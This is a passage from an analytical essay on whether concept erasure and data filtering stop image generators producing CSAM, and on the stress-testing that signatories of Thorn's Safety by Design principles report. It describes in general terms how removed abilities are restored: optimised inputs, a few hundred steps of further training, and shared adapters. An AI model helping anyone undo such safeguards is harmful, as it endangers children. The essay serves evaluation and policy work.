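UCE kept almost all of its effect after ordinary further training. It makes one direct edit, which redirects a name such as a celebrity's to something more general, such as "a person", and ordinary training seems not to change that edit. On violent and hateful content, UCE had little effect to begin with, as about two thirds of the pictures were still unsafe before any further training. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it was also the easiest method to get around with an optimised input. A developer would therefore rank UCE first if they tested only for accidental return, but last if they tested only with optimised inputs.

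Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain why concepts return. Training pushes the weights in certain directions. The push towards the erased concept is at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

where γ measures how far the new training overlaps with the erased concept, and α is the share of the clean picture that remains at a given noise level. If γ is 0.01 and α is 0.75, the push is at least 0.1. It can vanish only if the overlap is zero, which is unlikely when both sets of pictures show human faces. The researchers don't know whether the result extends to real, nonlinear generators.

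Erased objects sometimes reappeared without being requested. After the further training, one model generated a car, which had been erased, when the prompt was for an aeroplane. If sexual content behaved the same way, someone adapting a "safe" model for innocent purposes could accidentally restore its ability to generate such content.

This experiment is better evidence of surviving knowledge than most. Pictures of other celebrities can't teach a model one particular celebrity's face, so the knowledge must have survived. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that concepts erased by two well-known methods re-emerged in high quality after light further training, and concluded that the methods had left deeper representations intact. That may be right, but a model can also learn a concept it never had, as the Sprigatito test showed. When the new training pictures include the erased concept, its return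 doesn't show whether the model kept the concept or relearned it.

Other tests for leftover knowledge need a similar check. *TINA+* (2026) warns that even a random diffusion model can seem to recover a concept under one common technique. A tester should run the same procedure on a model that never learned the concept and count only the difference between the two results.

Whether a model retained a concept or relearned it makes little difference to the risk of misuse. The perfect-filter test suggests a limit to what erasure can achieve. Even if an erasure method left a model equivalent to one that had never seen the concept, the model could still be taught to draw it with 200 pictures, as Stable Diffusion was with Sprigatito. To do better, a method has to make the model resist relearning the concept.

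The 2026 results don't change this picture much. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brought explicit nudity back in models treated with six erasure methods, raising the average rate from 7.6 to 50.5 per cent on FLUX and from 8.6 to 40.3 per cent on Stable Diffusion. Their approach needs the original, unerased model to be public, in which case an offender could simply use that model. The result therefore matters mainly as a sign that newer designs are no safer than older ones. *VisualErase* (2026), which proposes a new defence, notes that most existing methods still work by redirecting text and never specify what the model should draw instead.

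### The cost of restoring the ability

For open weights, passing a prompt test isn't enough, because the test covers only the unaltered model. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make that training burdensome. A useful test therefore measures how many pictures and how much computing, time and skill somebody needs to bring the ability back. This extends t₁, the adaptation time in the security game, to the other resources an offender needs.

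Current evidence suggests that restoring a removed ability costs little. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers usually defeat the best tamper-resistant methods within several hundred training steps, although their developers often claim resistance to thousands of examples. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most of this research concerns language models.

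The measured effort needed to restore an ability is also only an upper limit, since somebody else may find an easier way. Testers can lower the limit by trying many kinds of alteration and reporting the one that works with the least effort. *TamperBench* similarly tests language models against a range of attacks and reports the worst damage. It counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general abilities, but acknowledges that real attackers may not need this. For CSAM, this condition would make the removal look more effective than it is, because an offender may not care whether the altered model keeps its other abilities.

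Only an authorised body can measure how much training would restore a model's ability to produce CSAM, but a developer can often measure this for the part of the ability that it removed. A developer that filtered out adult content, for example, could train a copy of the model on lawful adult pictures and record how much training restores that part. The copy would then contain both of the parts in Thorn's rule, so the developer should keep it secure and delete it afterwards. The developer would also need legal advice first, because generators asked for adults sometimes draw people who look younger. Such tests seem to be rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's language model gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before its release.

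### Is raising the cost worthwhile?

Defenders of filtering and erasure can accept nearly all of this and still think the methods are worth using. Many people who would type a prompt won't train a model, and a model without the ability is less likely to produce something illegal by accident. In the glasses experiment, retraining also didn't fully reverse the age shift. If restored models give worse results, some offenders may lose interest.

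Researchers are also trying to make the ability harder to restore. *Patronus* (2025) describes a safeguard for image generators whose training includes a simulated adversary. The adversary trains the model on unsafe pictures, and the developer then adjusts the model so that this training has less effect. Given the record of similar defences for language models, outsiders should test the safeguard before anyone relies on it.

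The main weakness of the argument from cost is that one offender can pay to restore the ability and share the result with others as a small adapter file. If restoration cost $10,000 and 1,000 people used the adapter, the cost would be $10 per person. Scarce training data might be a better obstacle than computing, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much it limits restoration. It looks like a weak obstacle for CSAM, since ordinary pictures of children are widely available and some offenders already have abuse images. Older models that never had the ability removed also remain available, although this matters less as new models become more realistic.

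The argument is much stronger for closed services. A provider that keeps its weights secret can check who its customers are, watch for repeated attempts, close accounts, and fix or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who plan an open release could widen access in stages, to find problems while they can still act on them.

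If the weights are closed, the failed prompts in the Sprigatito test are the relevant evidence, and removing a concept could be a real barrier. It would still be imperfect, because filters miss pictures in practice and, as Creţu and colleagues note, a determined person can open several accounts. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only on its own and say that its value alongside other defences still needs study. A provider that sells fine-tuning also lets customers supply the missing pictures, so it has to screen their uploads before it can say that the concept is gone.

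## What companies have promised to stress-test, and what they report

Few developers say outright that their models cannot produce CSAM, but several have promised to test for it. Thorn and All Tech Is Human drew up the Safety by Design principles, which ten companies signed in April 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined in July. The principles contain nine commitments on developing, deploying and maintaining models. In the two that concern testing, signatories promise to stress-test their own models during development for the ability to produce CSAM, and to assess models before hosting them.

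The tests must be "structured, scalable and consistent" and stay "within the bounds of law", and companies must use the findings to improve their models. The commitment sets no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark, and it doesn't require companies to publish failure rates. In the United States, where most of the signatories are based, the legal condition rules out the most direct test.

Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the paper behind the principles, but neither is on Thorn's list of signatories. Black Forest Labs, Midjourney, Runway and xAI are not on it either. Black Forest Labs' absence matters because its FLUX models are popular with makers of adapters.

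### The recommended tests

Some signatories committed only to the principles, and others also accepted the paper's detailed recommendations. In the paper, Thorn asks developers to red-team throughout development and again after any update that makes a model riskier. The lawful method Thorn offers is to check separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce adult sexual content.

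After each round, the developer should change the model so that it is less able to produce the bad output "given the same query". This is a weak measure of success, because a developer can meet it by training the model to handle the queries on its list, and a slightly different query might still produce the bad output. Testing the new version on new queries would show whether the improvement is general.

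Platforms should assess each model before hosting it. If a model can produce CSAM but wasn't optimised for it, and adding mitigations is impractical, the platform can run the model only on its own servers, where it can filter prompts and nobody can download the weights.

To assess a generator, Thorn suggests connecting it directly to a CSAM classifier, so that the combined system takes a prompt and returns only a score. This has the same legal problem as generating images and deleting them, and it is just as prone to false alarms.

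Platforms that can't test a model should send its developer a questionnaire. One question is whether the model is incapable of producing AI-generated CSAM, and the platform requests documents to support the answer. The developer of a general-purpose generator could rarely answer yes honestly, because a series of tests that produce no such material proves little.

Thorn also keeps a set of prompts and settings known to produce CSAM with particular models, and companies can ask for access. It warns that the set can help identify a model that can produce CSAM but can't provide assurance that a model is unable to. The paper lists a standard industry-wide test and third-party audits as "further opportunities", separate from the steps companies can take now.

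### Three companies that reported every quarter

Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to report every three months, and Thorn graded their answers. Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic video for film studios, was graded "not started" on stress-testing in the first report, in July 2024, and in the next two, which ran to January 2025. By the second report it had run two trial exercises and planned to begin regular red teaming in early 2025. The annual report, which covers the period to April 2025, describes the same two exercises and the same plan but gives no results.

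Metaphysic has a reasonable case for giving stress-testing low priority. Only its employees can use its models, studios supply the training data under contract, and people review every piece of generated media. These controls make misuse by the public unlikely, but they don't show whether the models can produce illegal outputs.

Invoke has no models of its own, so its grade was "not applicable". It did red-team one safeguard, its prompt monitor, and ran a new monitor alongside the old one before switching. It did not report what share of abusive prompts either monitor caught. Invoke says it has not found a case in which the monitor missed an abusive prompt and the user went unreported. But the company had no detector for abusive outputs, so it would have had trouble noticing such a case.

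The number of abusive prompts that Invoke detected is also hard to interpret. According to Thorn's summaries, the running total was 73 in October 2024 and 2,822 in January 2025. Invoke changed monitors between those reports, so the increase could come from a better detector, more abuse or both.

Civitai also received "not applicable" because it doesn't train models, but it hosts other people's, so the promise to assess models before hosting them applies. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI Annual Progress Report* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) records that Civitai had not begun testing new uploads for this capability, nor had it tested the models already on its site. Instead, it checked file names, tags, descriptions and sample images for signs of minors, and relied on users to report bad models. Civitai acknowledged that without formal stress-testing it might find such models late.

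Civitai had experimented with running fixed prompts through uploaded models and scoring the outputs automatically, and it expected to launch a trial version later in 2025. It put the accuracy of its existing output detectors at 75 to 80 per cent. If the detectors are equally accurate on harmful and harmless images, they would wrongly flag at least 200 of every 1,000 harmless outputs, which would make them of little use for finding models that rarely produce illegal images.

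A year after the first companies signed, none of these three had reported a regular programme for testing whether generators can produce CSAM. The clearest evidence of capability in their reports came from actual misuse. By the time of the annual report, Civitai had found 191 instances of AI-generated CSAM among the outputs of models running on its own servers and reported them to NCMEC. Some of those models could therefore produce it despite Civitai's safeguards.

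Civitai restored 15 of the 282 models it had removed, after adding mitigations. One mitigation it uses is a small adapter that suppresses a concept, and it hoped to extend the adapter to every Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on the site. Civitai says the aim is to eliminate the capability, but it reports no test of whether the adapter withstands determined prompting or further training. Many erasure methods that looked successful on ordinary prompts have failed such tests.

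### What the larger companies reported

The annual report was the first to cover the other eight signatories. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied links to their own transparency reports, and the rest answered Thorn's survey. The table shows what those five said about stress-testing:

| Company | What it tests | Who tests, and when | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All deployed models | In-house and outside experts, for every model | 100% of models tested; no failure rate |
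| Google | Text, image, video and audio models, with over 19,000 prompts | Before release, with further monitoring afterwards | Over 700,000 responses evaluated in 2024; no failure rate |
| Meta | Its models, for child exploitation and "CSAM-adjacent" violations | As part of its standard process for building models | None |
| Mistral AI | Text and multimodal models, automatically | In-house, partly with outside data, before release | 100% of newly hosted models assessed; no failure rate |
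| OpenAI | All image, video, audio and text models | Not stated | None |

Every figure in the last column measures activity. No company reports how often its models failed, how serious the failures were, or whether a model failed less often after the company changed it. Meta calls its testing highly effective but gives no figures to support this.

Google's figures are the most detailed, and they suggest a large programme. If its testers found no failures in 700,000 independent responses, the rule of three would put the failure rate on similar prompts below about four in a million. If they found 7,000 failures, the rate would be 1 per cent. The published figure fits both cases, because the number of responses means little without the number of failures, a point the Technology Coalition makes about failure counts. The responses also aren't independent, since there were about 37 for each prompt,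 and Google doesn't say how many were images or videos.

The 100 per cent figures cover less than they seem to. Anthropic had no models that could output images, video or audio during the reporting period, so its figure is about text. Mistral AI relies on Black Forest Labs, which never signed, for image generation, so its figure doesn't cover the pictures its users generate. Portnoff and Simpson note that Mistral AI had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to limit its models' ability to produce CSAM. A customer could easily make the mistake of assuming that Mistral AI's signature covers the image generator in its product.

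Mistral AI also said it had audited all its training datasets for CSAM. According to a footnote, this refers to its filter for sexual content in general. Such a filter can miss features of CSAM, and some exploitative pictures of children contain no nudity.

Other numbers in the report concern what users upload. Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM in prompts to its AI products in 2024, and Anthropic, whose models produced no images, reported 859 over roughly a year. These counts are useful to investigators, but they don't measure what a model can generate.

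Thorn offered to compare each company's actions with its promises. For the two testing commitments, the report includes this comparison only for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. It lists no gaps for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI because it includes no such comparison for their testing. As a result, the companies that accepted more scrutiny look worse than those that accepted less, which gives other companies a reason to decline the comparison.

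The first annual report appeared in October 2025, six months after the period it covers. Thorn says annual reports will now include the companies "who choose to participate". No second report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The latest joint figures therefore predate Sora 2, ChatGPT Images 2.5 and the scandal over Grok's image editing.

### Developers' own documents

System cards and model cards are more recent, and some contain results, such as OpenAI's scores for adult sexual content in Sora 2 and Images 2.5. Neither card gives a score for minors. In Thorn's survey, OpenAI also pointed to its card for the original Sora for how well its classifier predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18. That helps outsiders judge one safeguard, but it doesn't show how often the whole system fails.

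Black Forest Labs reports only a relative improvement for its FLUX.2 models, but it is one of the few developers of open image models to mention outside testing for this risk.

Google told Thorn that it publishes model cards for its most capable models and its open ones, and longer technical reports for its most advanced models. Stability AI promised to publish a transparency report every year from 2025. In announcing its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, the company said it wants to share how it develops and releases its models. Such an account can help readers judge whether a company takes the risk seriously, but they need test results to judge whether its process works.

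Thorn's 2024 paper suggests adding a child-safety section to model cards, which would make the cards easier to compare. The section covers what a model can produce, whether anyone has red-teamed it, and, for open models, whether the training data mixes depictions of adults and children. By the time of the annual report, Anthropic and Metaphysic had added such a section, while Civitai and Mistral AI had not. The template includes a description of the developer's testing but has no field for the number of attempts or failures. Adding those two numbers would take little work, since a company that tests systematically should already have them.

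### What a pledge can prove

A signed commitment is evidence that a company has accepted responsibility for the problem. Staff who want to run tests can cite it when a product team is in a hurry, and journalists and regulators can ask about it. Without the principles, outsiders would probably not know that Civitai had no capability test for uploads or that Metaphysic had postponed its red teaming.

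The companies' answers to Thorn prove much less about any particular model, because Thorn did not verify them, as it states prominently. Thorn also isn't fully independent. It sells detection software and consulting, its 2024 paper lists its own red-teaming service as a resource, and OpenAI told Thorn that it uses Thorn's CSAM classifier. These ties give Thorn expertise and access that few other organisations have, but they also make it awkward for Thorn to criticise companies it supplies.

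The companies also do not use a common test. One may try blunt requests that any filter would catch, while another hires experts to find unusual ones, so the second could report more failures even if its model is safer. Even if the companies used the same prompts, they would need to agree on what counts as a failure. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* gives differences between countries' legal definitions as one reason research in this area is sparse.

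Because of the legal limits, companies must also draw conclusions about CSAM from tests on other content. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the methods most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect". None of the survey answers explains how a company draws such conclusions from lawful results. Meta's phrase "CSAM-adjacent", for instance, could cover anything from revealing pictures of adults to pictures of clothed children. These stand-ins provide evidence of very different strength, so an outsider needs to know which one a company used before giving its result any weight.

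Company tests may also differ from real misuse. An interview study from Edinburgh, published in AI and Society in 2026, found such a gap, though it drew on only seven UK practitioners. Thorn recommends following offenders' discussions to find weaknesses that red teaming missed, and Google says it uses intelligence vendors and monitors social media for this purpose. The IWF (2026), which works with AI developers among its members, says it has seen some services launch generative tools without adequate safeguards.

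### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies can argue that publishing details would help offenders. Civitai raised this concern about model cards, saying that extra safety information might guide people towards models without proper safeguards. The concern is reasonable, since a list of successful prompts or a table showing which downloadable model failed most often would be dangerous.

The risk of helping offenders doesn't justify withholding everything about a test. An offender learns almost nothing from the number of attempts, the date of the test, the type of lawful content used in place of illegal content, or whether outsiders took part. A failure rate is more sensitive, particularly for an open-weight model that nobody can recall. For a closed service, the company could publish the rate after fixing the problem, as OpenAI already does for adult sexual content. Mistral AI declined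 to disclose even how well its classifiers perform, so readers can't judge the filter that its safety claims partly depend on.

### What confidential outside review could add

An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine the prompts and failures and publish only a summary. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, says third-party assessments find problems that internal teams miss. It calls for partnerships between governments and companies so that such testing can be lawful.

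The reviewer could begin by checking records, which doesn't require generating any images. To verify a claim that a company tested 100 per cent of its models, the reviewer would compare a list of releases with the test dates and see whether each test covered images or only text. The records would also show whether staff stopped testing when they ran out of time, and whether the company released a model despite a bad result.

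Next, the reviewer could run lawful tests with prompts the company has never seen, to find out whether it had fixed a general weakness or only the prompts on its own list. The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. For a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, that would take about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure. Using the same prompts at several companies would also let the reviewer compare the companies, which readers of the current reports cannot do.

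In Britain, an authorised reviewer might eventually be able to compare a company's lawful tests with a direct test. UK AISI says it will work with the Home Office to consult industry, child-safety groups, police and academics on the conditions for direct testing.

A company under confidential review could choose a lenient reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees, or suppress an unfavourable summary. Published standards would make this harder by fixing in advance what a review must cover. A working group of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, voted in September 2025 to send a draft standard based on Safety by Design to ballot. Thorn has also released a safety protocol with AISI, and says that technical standards make third-party audits possible. For outsiders to trust a review, the company would have to agree before testing starts to let the reviewer publish the scope, the number of attempts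 and the overall verdict, whatever the result.
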